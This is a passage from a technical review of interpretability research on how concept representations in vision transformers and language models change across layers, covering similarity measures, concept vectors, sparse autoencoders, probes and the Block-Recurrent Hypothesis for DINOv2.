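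Directions in real networks also turn from layer to layer, though not in clean rotations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) followed steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, through four language models with 28 to 34 layers. The cosine between two versions of a direction was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart and close to that of random directions when they were eight apart. However, versions of one direction, for a risk-taking persona, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 when they were 14 to 16 layers apart. The pattern of relations between different directions at the same layer persisted at every depth, as in the rotation example. Averaging each direction over many layers before comparing it with the others destroyed this pattern.

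### Comparing relations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares these relations and ignores the directions themselves. A researcher picks a set of images, computes the similarity of every pair at layer 4, and does the same at layer 8. This gives one table of similarities per layer, and the correlation between the two tables measures how well the relations match. In the rotation example, the correlation is 1. The same procedure works with concept vectors in place of images.

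Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a closely related measure. Let X be a table of layer-4 activations with one row per image, after subtracting the average of each column, and let Y be the same for layer 8. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of images at layer 4, and L = YYᵀ contains those at layer 8. The linear form of CKA is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

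where the sums run over all pairs of images i and j. This is the cosine between the two tables of dot products, with each table read as one long list. It equals 1 if the relations are the same up to an overall scale. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so it leaves K and L equal. The layers may also differ in width, because K and L always have one row and one column per image.

CKA gives a single number for the similarity between two whole layers, so it can miss the loss of one concept. Suppose four images have the layer-4 activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first number distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes and the second striped from plain objects. If the next layers set the second number to zero, a probe for "striped" would fall from perfect accuracy to chance. CKA would still be 0.994, because the indoor–outdoor difference accounts for most of the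 similarities between images that CKA compares. Concepts that account for little of the variation between images are the easiest to miss. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, and Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, both point out that CKA does not identify which features two layers share.

Relations between named concepts provide a more specific test. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) examined pairs such as "mammal" and "dog". The vectors for the broader and narrower concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 across layers, and the difference between them was nearly perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. Both relations persisted from layer to layer. A layer that preserves them keeps "dog" in the same position relative to "mammal",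 even if both vectors change direction.

### Carrying a direction forward

The network's own computation can map a direction from one layer to another. A researcher can add the "striped" direction to an activation at layer 4, run the layers in between, and measure how the activation at layer 8 changes. In the rotation example it changes by exactly (0, 1), the direction of "striped" at layer 8, so a researcher can use this test to detect a shared concept that the cosine misses.

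Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, turned this idea into a definition. Let f be the function that the layers in between compute. The concept vectors v₁ at the earlier layer and v₂ at the later one are consistent if, for every input with earlier activation a,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

A smooth function can provably meet this condition only if it is linear, apart from a periodic component with period v₁. An ordinary nonlinear network will almost never satisfy that, so failing the exact test is weak evidence that a concept has changed. The size of the failure is more informative. For "striped" in a late part of ResNet-50, the ordinary concept vector at the later layer gave a smaller error than a random vector but a larger one than a vector optimised to match, and even the optimised vector left some error. The standard method therefore found vectors that partly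 corresponded.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that TCAV scores for the same concept can conflict between layers. These scores show whether moving along a concept direction tends to raise the output for a class. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, moving along the "cross" direction tended to raise the output for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at another. Probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so the concept could be read from all of them. In ResNet-50, moving along the "striped" direction tended to raise the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard" at the penultimate layer tested but had no clear effect at earlier ones.

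Such conflicts between layers were in the minority. For each concept and class, Nicolson and colleagues computed a score that is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of a random baseline and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for ResNet-50, which means that about 92 to 93% of layers were on the majority side. But 23% of the scores for the artificial images and 14% for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A study that tests only one layer therefore risks reaching a conclusion that testing another layer would reverse.

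Nicolson and colleagues suspect that scores conflict between layers because the layers represent different components of the same concept. Contaminated vectors, which partly encode other concepts, could also cause this. In another of their experiments, all red shapes in the training images were triangles, and the "red" vector then scored highly for the class "striped triangles". The network made no errors on these triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. The "red" vector also partly encoded "triangle". If the amount of contamination varies with depth, scores can conflict between layers even when the concept stays the same.

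*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) builds one global concept vector for all layers. The method first compresses each layer's concept vectors to a common size. It then trains a small network to give one concept's vectors similar codes across layers, and to separate them from vectors made with random images. Another network merges the codes into one, and a decoder for each layer converts the merged code into a direction in that layer.

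The TCAV scores of these new directions vary much less across layers. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But He and colleagues included the variance of the scores across layers in the training loss, with three times the weight of the term that preserves the original vectors. The fall in variance therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but is little evidence of whether the layers already shared a concept. The method also changed how much a concept appeared to influence a class. For "cobwebbed" and the class "spider web" in ResNet50V2, the average score rose from 0.644 to 0.784.

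Other results suggest the global vector is useful. It highlighted the zebra's body more precisely than the original vectors did and was harder to manipulate. When the researchers altered the "dotted" example images to make the concept look important for zebras, the ordinary score at the targeted layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. A vector that pools many layers could have these advantages even if the layers represented quite different things. One could test whether the method finds consistency or creates it by giving it mismatched vectors, such as "striped" from one layer and "paisley" from another. If the scores became just as stable, the consistency would come from the method. As it stands, GCAV mostly imposes consistency, and the evidence comes from three convolutional networks.

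### Matching what activates a feature

Researchers can also match features by the images that activate them, without comparing directions. A feature's activation profile is the list of its values over a fixed set of images. Suppose a feature at layer 4 has the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 on four images, and a feature at layer 8 has the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 on the same images. The images have the same order in both profiles, so the rank correlation is 1.

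Järve and colleagues used such profiles to follow features through depth and training time. They trained a small ViT with 12 blocks on ImageNet for 300 epochs, and trained SAEs on its CLS tokens at many layers and stages of training. To look for a feature at another layer, they applied the original SAE there and checked whether the feature's profile stayed the same. They also trained a new SAE at that layer and searched its 960 latents for the best match. If the feature's direction had rotated between layers, the first method would fail because it uses the old direction, but the second could still find the feature. They kept the higher of the two scores.

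They define migration as a shift, during training, in the layer where a feature is most detectable. Most migration happened early in training and was towards the input. Where and when migration was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Migration towards the output was rare and never involved more than about 4% of the features from any one layer and training stage. Later layers settled sooner and more firmly than earlier ones. A feature's depth in a finished network therefore depends partly on training, and the same feature may have been easiest to find a few layers closer to the output in an earlier checkpoint.

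Calling this "migration" overstates how closely the features match. Järve and colleagues count a feature as present in a layer if its score there is more than half its best score elsewhere, so a feature with only weak matches is still assigned a path through the network. Profiles also depend on the images, so features for two things that always appear together in the test set can have nearly the same profile. The study covers one small architecture trained on labelled images, and its method may need changes to work on patch tokens or CLIP.

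A crosscoder makes the matching part of the training. It is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Its encoder combines the activations x¹, x², and so on from all the layers into a single list of latents z, and a separate decoder for each layer l rebuilds that layer's activation:

z = σ(W_enc¹ x¹ + W_enc² x² + … + b)

x̂ˡ = W_decˡ z + bˡ

Each latent has one activity level for an image but a separate direction at each layer. In the rotation example, a single "striped" latent could have the direction (1, 0) at layer 4 and (0, 1) at layer 8. If the length of a latent's direction is near zero at some layer, the latent contributes almost nothing there, so the lengths show at which layers it is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists crosscoders among the methods for extracting features from several layers at once.

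Crosscoders share a difficulty with GCAV. If training allows only a fixed number of active latents, using one latent for both layers leaves another free, so the crosscoder may merge features that merely tend to occur together. A shared latent is therefore good evidence that the same inputs matter at both layers, but weaker evidence that the network treats the two directions as one concept. One could test the latter by changing the activation along the earlier direction and checking whether the activation along the later one changes.

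### Clusters and links

In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a cluster of activations, which may have any shape, instead of assuming it is a direction. They give each activation a degree of membership in every cluster. To compare two layers, they check whether pairs of image patches that share a cluster at one layer also share one at the other. Their concept-based alignment score averages this agreement over all pairs, and they can break it down to compare individual clusters.

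The study applied the method to four ViTs of the same size: a label-trained model, CLIP, DINO and MAE. DINO and MAE trained on images alone. DINO learns to give matching outputs for altered views of an image, and MAE learns to fill in missing patches. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the patch tokens changed most around layer 6 or 7, which divided the layers into two blocks. In the label-trained model, the sharpest change came between layers 9 and 10. Early layers matched better across models than late ones. Comparing individual clusters was more informative than the overall score. At layer 6, DINO and MAE's clusters matched closely for blur and zebra stripes but poorly for fountains and fog.

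Clustering the same activations twice can give different results, which lowers the alignment score. In the late layers of most of the models, two runs on the same activations had an alignment of only about 0.84, so a score of 0.84 between two different late layers may be as high as the method can go. Unrelated clusterings can also score high. If two of them each divide the patches into 100 equal groups with sharp boundaries, they agree on about 98% of pairs of patches, because most pairs are in different groups in both clusterings. This figure changes if patches can belong partly to several groups, but the score still needs a baseline from the same layers.

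*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses clusters to find which earlier concepts contribute to a later one, which is a different question from whether two layers hold the same concept. The method uses the network's activations at each layer to divide images of one class into regions, and groups similar regions into concepts. It then links concepts in different layers. A link's strength is the share of the later concept's image regions whose later-layer activation moves towards that concept when the earlier-layer activation is shifted slightly along the earlier concept's direction. This is a TCAV score with a hidden-layer concept in place of the output class.

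In VGG16, a convolutional network, the connectome for "tow truck" linked "wheel" and "asphalt" at one layer to "wheel on the road" at the next. Kowal and colleagues also used links to study errors, such as ResNet-50 mistaking a tricycle for a rickshaw. From the second of the four layers they examined, the tricycle's folding hood resembled the concepts for rickshaws. In three networks that they analysed at every layer, including one transformer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 between 30% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell to about two at the end, typically one for the object and one for the background.

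Several checks support the method. Suppressing the concepts it found lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, and concepts with stronger paths to the output tended to produce higher scores for the class. But a strong link in the connectome shows only that a concept contributes to one in a later layer, not that the two are the same concept. "Wheel" would have a strong link to an unchanged "wheel" in the next layer, but it also contributes strongly to "wheel on the road", which is a different concept.

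### Whether every direction drifts

All these comparisons need a baseline. If any direction in a network would turn by the same amount between two layers, then the turn in the "striped" direction isn't specific to stripes. Two text-only studies of language models measured how much directions turned and how stable the relations between them were.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, including certainty, negation and sentiment, through 29 language models. A concept's direction at each layer was the difference between the average activations for sentences with and without the concept. Henry divided the layers into zones, each around a peak in how well the two groups of sentences separate, and compared the direction at the start of each zone with the one at its end. The cosine between them averaged only 0.285 and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of concept-model pairs.

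Measurement error explains little of this gap. When Henry split the sentences in half and estimated the direction twice at the same layer, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. That test used the layers where the concept was clearest, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier, but noise alone is unlikely to account for so large a gap. The exact value of 0.285 is less meaningful because cosines tended to be lower in longer zones, so drawing the boundaries differently would change the average.

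Henry's test rules out a noisy estimate as the cause of the turning, but it doesn't show whether the turning is specific to concepts. Showing that would require checking whether vectors for pseudo-concepts, made from arbitrary groups of inputs, turn as much.

The relations between concepts can change very little from layer to layer. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, built vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space" in four language models. From about a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer, the similarities between concept vectors had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. This could happen whether the directions all turned together, as in the rotation example, or hardly turned at all.

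Stable relations between concepts also need to be compared with a baseline, because every layer processes the same inputs. Gangloff found that simple word statistics captured how closely the mathematical concepts were related at least as well as the concept vectors did, and that none of this structure remained in the vectors once the word statistics were accounted for. The relations may have stayed the same largely because the vocabulary of the texts did. In an image encoder, "tiger" and "zebra" could likewise remain neighbours at every layer because their photographs share colours and backgrounds. Comparing the relations with similarities computed from simple image statistics would help to show whether the layers hold the same concepts or only reflect the same image features.

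None of the vision studies discussed here measures how far a pseudo-concept's vector drifts from its own earlier version. Nicolson et al. come closest, comparing the later "striped" vector with random vectors, including some made from random sets of images. But they replaced only the later vector, so their result shows that "striped" at one layer matches "striped" at the next better than it matches something random, not that "striped" keeps its direction better than a meaningless vector would. Other studies use random vectors for different purposes. He et al. use them as contrasting examples in training, and Kowal et al. use random directions to check that their concepts matter to the output.

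The full control would take little compute on a ViT. It would involve sorting the images into arbitrary groups, keeping the same groups at every layer, and computing their vectors the same way as for real concepts. If the vector for "striped" rotated no more than the vectors for the arbitrary groups, its falling cosine similarity would reflect a general change of coordinates. If it rotated more or less, the difference would be evidence about the concept. ViTs have a residual stream like that of language models, so concept directions probably rotate there too, but the text results cannot show how much, or whether the vectors for arbitrary groups would also rotate.

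## Which concepts become readable at which depth

In convolutional networks, colours and edges become readable in earlier layers than whole objects, partly because early layers combine only nearby pixels. Attention removes that restriction, but trained ViTs mostly follow the same order. How strictly they appear to follow it depends on the measurement method.

### Colours first, objects last

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons in four ViTs that differ only in training. All four have 12 blocks and represent each token with 768 numbers. One learned from the class labels of ImageNet-21k, a large version of ImageNet. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images, MAE learned by filling in missing patches, and CLIP learned from images with captions. The neurons were the 768 outputs of each block's MLP, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

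The labels came from CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron the word whose CLIP scores best match the neuron's activations. The researchers supplied 20,000 common English words and 113,305 images, of which 50,000 came from ImageNet. They then discarded every neuron whose match was worse than the average for its layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer and 1,450 of the words as labels. The researchers used two chatbots to help sort these words into categories, including 45 colours, 74 textures and materials, 254 natural elements and organisms, and 449 objects and machines.

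Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models and were almost absent from the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers and then declined without disappearing. Objects and organisms started with small shares and dominated the late layers. The number of distinct labels roughly doubled with depth, from under 100 in the early layers. Early layers had just as many labelled neurons, but more of them shared a label. In the first layer of the label-trained model, 19 neurons were labelled "green", while most labels in late layers occurred only once or twice.

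The researchers also used a network trained on human ratings to score the visual complexity of the five images that most activated each neuron. Average complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last. This measure does not use CLIP's labels, so it is partly independent evidence for the same trend.

Concepts appeared in the same broad order in ResNet-50, the convolutional network tested for comparison, though its middle layers had more texture neurons than those of the ViTs. Attention to the whole image evidently doesn't make object concepts appear in the first layers. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts need several rounds of nonlinear computation, regardless of how much of the image is available in each round.

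### What training changes

The four models were most alike in their early layers. Almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers were for textures and materials, which fits a network that has to reconstruct missing patches. MAE also had the fewest distinct labels, and the label-trained model tended to have the most. CLIP had the largest share of objects in most layers, and about a quarter of its late neurons had labels for activities, such as "golf" or "cooking". This may come from its training data, since captions often mention what people are doing. In DINOv2, places and activities peaked in the middle layers, and objects rose steeply in the last one.

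*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) probed vision encoders with about a billion parameters for linguistic properties and found that training with text matters most in late layers. In CLIP, surface form became readable early, grammatical regularities peaked at intermediate depth, and semantic organisation appeared only about 90% of the way through the network. DINO and MAE models of that size developed surface information but only limited grammatical and semantic structure.

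Further training for one task, called fine-tuning, can also change the concepts in late layers. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned the label-trained model, DINOv2 and CLIP to recognise either 200 species of bird or eight kinds of blood cell. Both tasks reduced the number of distinct labels in the late layers. After training on blood cells, more neurons had colour and texture labels, and fewer had labels for organisms, objects or activities.

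After training on birds, the three models had more colour labels but, on average, only slightly more organism labels. CLIP's late layers shifted strongly towards organisms, while organism labels in the other two models hardly changed. CLIP was also the least accurate on the bird task, at 80%, compared with 84% for the label-trained model and 87% for DINOv2. The researchers suggest that the other two already had suitable concepts.

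The blood-cell result is harder to interpret because the images used for labelling were mostly everyday pictures. A neuron that had come to detect a particular kind of cell nucleus would have no matching images among them, and might be labelled "purple" because other purple things activated it. The choice of images could therefore explain some of the apparent return to simple concepts.

### Whether CLIP's labels create the pattern

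A more general objection is that CLIP supplies the labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that such labels depend on a fixed vocabulary and miss concepts that CLIP represents poorly. The method is also partly circular when the network under study is a CLIP model, because late neurons contribute almost directly to the kind of output that produces the labels. A late neuron may therefore match a word better than an early neuron with an equally clear function.

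This circularity probably does not cause the progression from colours to objects. The same CLIP model evaluates every layer, so a general bias toward object words would add objects at all depths. The trend also appears in DINOv2 and MAE, which were trained without text.

The doubling in the number of concepts is less certain, because some of it may reflect the vocabulary of the labels. English has far fewer common words for colours than for objects, and the study's labels included ten times as many object words as colour words. If 60 early neurons each responded to a different shade of green, they might all get the label "green" and count as one concept, while 60 late neurons that each responded to a different animal would count as 60.

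The word list also limits which concepts can appear in the first layers, because none of the study's categories covers lines, curves or positions in the image. CLIP-Dissect averages over the image, so it can easily miss a neuron that detects an edge in one patch. Colour may dominate the first layer partly because common words and whole-image averages capture it better than other simple properties.

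The per-layer threshold keeps roughly the same number of neurons in every layer, so it cannot show that some layers are harder to label than others. Dorszewski and colleagues report that a fixed threshold would give DINOv2 more concepts but leave the category trends unchanged.

More than half of the neurons fell below the threshold, and those may still carry information about colour or other concepts. The labelled neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which need not be meaningful individually. A block could write "red" along a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates, none of which would be labelled "red". The disappearance of colour labels therefore means that few individual coordinates track colour in late layers, although a probe could still find it there.

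### Labels from people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of a label-trained ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, and examines their latents instead of single coordinates. It categorises 200 latents per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, by hand instead of using CLIP's labels. All three models again progress from colours and lines in the early layers to objects and other semantic concepts in the late ones.

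This is the best evidence that the broad order does not depend on CLIP's judgement or on a list of words. It isn't fully independent of the models' outputs, because the annotators could also see class labels and logit-lens words for each latent. These labels and words were especially informative in late layers, and may have made annotators more likely to see an object there.

The hand labels also described concepts missing from the word list. In the label-trained ViT, latents in the second layer responded to curves at particular angles, and together they covered all angles. Other early latents responded to one row, column or patch of the image, regardless of its content. A latent in the first layer detected L-shaped corners when they fit the patch grid, but not when they were split across several patches. By layer 5, one latent responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The early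 concepts were thus tied to single patches, even though attention could already combine information from the whole image.

In the study's example of a street sign photograph, the latents that contributed most to the prediction represented stripes, then diagonal lines, then curves in the first three layers, and letters and numerals from the fourth layer on. In later layers, these combined with a latent for a wide board to form a signboard. For a tabby cat, whiskers appeared in the third layer, long before the cat's face, so an early layer can represent a specific part of an object as well as simple textures.

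In a blind test, the researchers and 16 people without training in the field rated how easy latents and neurons were to interpret. Latents scored higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, because many middle latents represented concepts such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Few such concepts have a common name, so a word list will miss them, and a per-layer threshold will hide how many are missing.

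As a rough check, the SAEs also suggest that the number of concepts grows over much of the network, but not at its end. Deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more active latents per token, to reach the same reconstruction quality. The last two layers needed fewer, whereas Dorszewski and colleagues found more distinct labels in late layers, with DINOv2's sharpest rise in the last layer.

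### Sparse autoencoders in CLIP

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) trained SAEs on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest latents at layer 11 represented the bridge itself, those at layers 5 and 8 represented its triangular shape, and those at layer 2 were hard to interpret. The researchers noted that the layer-2 latents responded mainly to individual patches. They had chosen example images by latent activity across the whole image, which may have made these latents look less meaningful than they were.

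Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six layers of a 24-layer CLIP encoder in *VisualScratchpad*. They describe colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the late layers, and they chose layer 18 for its object concepts. In the 12-layer encoder, the middle layers showed only the shape of the bridge, and the object appeared just before the end. Objects may appear earlier, relative to depth, in the larger network, or the difference may come from the choice of examples. Both descriptions rely on selected pictures and give no counts, so they support the general order but not a particular layer at which objects appear.

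SAEs can produce latents for concepts that are absent from the input, which complicates their use as evidence. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trained SAEs on the activations that a CLIP encoder produced for random noise. The early layers still gave latents for low-level patterns and repeating textures, such as mesh or grass, and the later layers gave latents for coherent concepts, such as dog ears and odometers.

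One explanation is that the trained network pushes any input along the directions it has learned. The progression would then be real and come from the network's weights, but a coherent latent would not prove that the SAE's training images contained the concept. Measuring how much of the progression comes from learning would require repeating the analysis on a network with random weights.

### Boundaries and distance

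Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, included such a control in a study of two spatial properties. For each image patch, linear probes predicted whether it contained an object boundary and how far its contents were from the camera. The study used a single 12-block ViT that had been trained on class labels, not on boundaries or distances. In the results, layer 0 refers to the patch vectors before the first block.

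The boundary score is average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks boundary patches above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.34 on the test images. The distance error is an average in metres, and lower is better.

| Layer | Boundary score | Boundary score, random weights | Distance error (m) | Distance error, random weights (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
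| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 | 1.195 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 | 1.111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 | 1.094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 | 1.122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 | 1.091 |

Sanghavi concludes that boundaries are most readable at layer 5 and distance at layer 8, because distance depends on cues from across the image, such as perspective and relative size. The results only partly support this. The distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to three decimal places, so it does not establish a three-layer gap. Probes with a small hidden layer did not show that gap either, detecting boundaries best at layers 6 and 7 and estimating distance best at layer 6.

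The rise towards the peak gives better evidence of an order. By layer 3, the boundary score had reached 0.817, making 96% of its improvement from layer 0 to its best layer. The distance error had made only 20% of its improvement by layer 3, but 95% by layer 4. Boundaries therefore did become readable first, but by about one layer rather than three.

Both properties became harder to read by the last layer. The boundary score there was barely above the random network's, while the distance error was still somewhat lower than the random network's. These probes used only patch tokens from a label-trained network, so the decline may differ in CLIP. In both the probes and the neuron labels, though, simple local properties become less prominent near the output.

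Sanghavi also tested whether the network carries its distance estimate forward. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi replaced the part of one image's activations along the probe's distance direction with the corresponding part from the other image. After a change at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the estimated distance remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. Sanghavi infers that each layer partly computes distance anew.

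But each layer had its own probe, and the direction that best indicates distance may differ between layers. Suppose the directions at layers 8 and 9 have a cosine similarity of 0.76 and the probes are otherwise alike. The layer-9 probe would then detect only 76% of the change, even if the block between the layers left it untouched. Comparing the probe directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

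### Separation in the last layers

Whole-image concepts can become more distinct in the same late layers where boundaries become harder to read. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured how much the activations for one concept overlap with those for others. They used 1,000 concepts from Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which people have marked and named objects and regions. For each concept, they found the average direction of the activations from 50 images. They then defined a "capsule" as the narrowest cone around this direction that contains all 50 activations, cut off at the lengths of the shortest and longest.

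To score a capsule, they used 50 new images of the concept and an equal number of images without it. If p is the share of the concept images that fall inside the capsule and q is the share of the others, then

separation = p / (p + q).

A score of 0.5 means the capsule does not distinguish the concept, and 1 means it excludes every other image. In several vision encoders, the score rose markedly towards the last layers.

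Separation rises from a very low level. Averaged over all layers and concepts, it was 0.551 in one CLIP encoder, 0.533 in a larger one and 0.504 in the encoder of Qwen2-VL, an adapter-based model. In the first encoder, 94.1% of new concept images fell inside their concept's capsule, so the score of 0.551 implies that roughly 77% of images without the concept did too.

Part of the overlap comes from the method, because one unusual image can widen the cone. When Tang and colleagues tightened the boundaries to exclude the most extreme images, the score for visual concepts rose by 0.061, but the capsules missed about a third more of the new concept images. A capsule also fits badly when a concept has several forms. At layer 12 of the first CLIP encoder, the activations for "stripes" formed two clusters, and a cone that includes both also includes the space between them.

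A linear probe needs only one direction along which two groups differ, so it can succeed even when their capsules overlap almost completely. Concepts may therefore become readable before the late rise in separation, which is better evidence that the last layers pull images of the same concept closer together. In a CLIP model that Tang and colleagues trained from scratch, the cones in the last block narrowed to less than half their initial width during training, while those in blocks 2 to 8 widened.

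The published averages combine Visual Genome concepts as different as "zebra", "field", "coffee" and "red", so they cannot show whether colours become distinct earlier than objects. They are compatible with the decline Sanghavi reported, since a network can group whole images by content while its patch tokens lose details of layout, but the two studies used different models and mostly different kinds of concept.

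### Whether simple concepts disappear

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found colour in the last block of a 12-layer CLIP encoder, which is evidence against the idea that later layers replace simple concepts with complex ones. The method splits the weight matrix of each attention head into its main directions, then uses CLIP's text encoder to describe them. One head in the last block had directions for shades of white, brown, green and other colours. Dorszewski and colleagues found almost no colour among the neurons they labelled, but the two results are compatible because they examined the outputs of the MLPs and not those of the attention heads. A count of MLP neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether a late layer still processes colour.

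Other methods also find simple and complex concepts in the same layer. *FaCT* (2025) reports "red surface" alongside "baby faces" and "shoreline" in a late layer of a convolutional network, and "bright yellow" alongside the beak of a particular bird in a ViT. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) traced the units that contribute most to CLIP's output and found that the share of units for objects, abstract ideas and written text increased gradually with depth. The proportions therefore shift from simple to complex concepts with depth, but individual layers contain both.

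The layer at which a concept first becomes readable is less certain than the order in which concepts appear, because a better decoder can find the same concept at an earlier layer. *iLens* (2026) compared several ways of decoding image tokens inside 14 models that accept images, testing for shapes, colours, objects, attributes and relations. Its own decoder recovered these concepts more accurately than existing decoders, and at earlier layers of the same models.

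## Whether vision encoders work in distinct phases

Although individual layers mix simple and complex concepts, many researchers divide a vision encoder's layers into phases. A phase is a group of neighbouring layers that resemble one another more than they resemble other layers, or that do the same kind of work.

This definition covers claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the activations of neighbouring layers are similar. A stronger claim is that a measured curve, such as probe accuracy, bends at a particular layer. The strongest is that the layers within a phase perform interchangeable computation, so that one could replace another.

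### Why similar neighbours prove little

The search for phases usually starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of layers. A phase shows up as a square of high values along the table's diagonal. To locate a boundary, one can try every possible cut and score it:

score = average similarity of layers on the same side − average similarity of layers on opposite sides.

In a hypothetical six-layer network with two distinct phases of three layers each, the similarity is 0.9 between layers in the same phase and 0.5 between layers in different phases. In a second six-layer network with no phases, the similarity is 0.9 between adjacent layers and falls by 0.1 with each further step, down to 0.5 between layers 1 and 6.

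| Cut | Score with two true phases | Score with smooth decline |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 or 5 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| After layer 2 or 4 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| After layer 3 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The best cut is in the middle of both networks, but the second network has no boundary there or anywhere else. A search returns a best cut whether or not a boundary exists, so the drop in score when the cut moves by one layer is more informative. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.13 in the first network, but only from 0.17 to 0.14 in the second.

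The residual stream adds to the problem, because two neighbouring layers share everything except the latest addition. Suppose a token's starting vector and each layer's addition all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between layer a and a later layer b is then √((a + 1)/(b + 1)), which is 0.82 for layers 1 and 2, 0.96 for layers 11 and 12, and 0.39 for layers 1 and 12. The late layers would look like a phase even though each adds something unrelated to the rest.

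### The Block-Recurrent Hypothesis

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the claim of interchangeable computation in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They first found squares of high similarity in several ViTs that differ in size and training, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. They then asked whether one set of weights, applied repeatedly, could replace a whole run of layers.

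Their Block-Recurrent Hypothesis says that it can. Let f_ℓ(x) be the activations of a trained ViT at layer ℓ for an image x. For every ℓ, there should be k reusable blocks B_1 to B_k, with k much smaller than ℓ, and repeat counts n_1 to n_k that add up to ℓ, such that

average over images of ‖f_ℓ(x) − (B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1))(x)‖ ≤ ε.

B_1^(n_1) means applying block B_1 n_1 times with the same weights, and ∘ means feeding one block's output into the next. The double bars denote the total difference over all tokens. The condition applies at every layer, so a substitute that imitates only the final output does not satisfy it. The number of applications equals the number of original layers, so the computation stays the same. The hypothesis does not fix the permitted error ε, and any network satisfies it if ε is large enough, so it is a matter of degree.

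To decide where one block should take over from another, Jacobs and colleagues used a procedure they call max-cut. For the 12-layer base version of DINOv2, they compared each token's activation at one layer with the same token's activation at every other layer, using 10,000 images. The procedure gives each run of layers the average of all the values in its square of the similarity table, including the similarity of each layer with itself. It then looks for the k runs with the highest total. It does this step by step, building the best division of the first j layers into t runs from the best divisions into t − 1 runs:

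best(t, j) = maximum over i of [best(t − 1, i) + score of layers i + 1 to j].

With two runs, DINOv2's layers split after layer 7. With three, the runs were layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, and with four, they were layers 1–4, 5–7, 8–10 and 11–12. The researchers set the number of runs, so the result does not show how many phases DINOv2 has.

This score favours short runs, because a single layer has a perfect similarity with itself. In the smooth six-layer network above, the score is 1.84 for a cut after layer 1 and 1.82 for a cut in the middle. The procedure sets a minimum run length, but the two-layer run at the end of DINOv2 could still be partly due to this bias. The bias can't explain the cut after layer 7, because in a smoothly changing network the highest-scoring single cut would be near one end.

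### Rebuilding DINOv2 from a few blocks

Jacobs and colleagues then trained substitutes for DINOv2, which they call Raptors. A two-block Raptor applies its first block seven times, in place of layers 1 to 7, and its second block five times, in place of layers 8 to 12. Training compares the result with DINOv2 after every application:

loss = Σ over layers ℓ of ‖Raptor's activations at ℓ − DINOv2's activations at ℓ‖.

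Early training also includes single steps that start from DINOv2's correct activations. Later, the blocks continue from their own output, so they learn to handle accumulated errors. A three-block Raptor trained only on single steps reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on its own output raised this to 72.7%, and further changes, mainly training all three blocks jointly, raised it to 83.0%.

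The final comparison used linear probes on the outputs of Raptor and DINOv2. The probes predicted the class of the whole image, the category of each pixel (segmentation) and the distance of each pixel from the camera.

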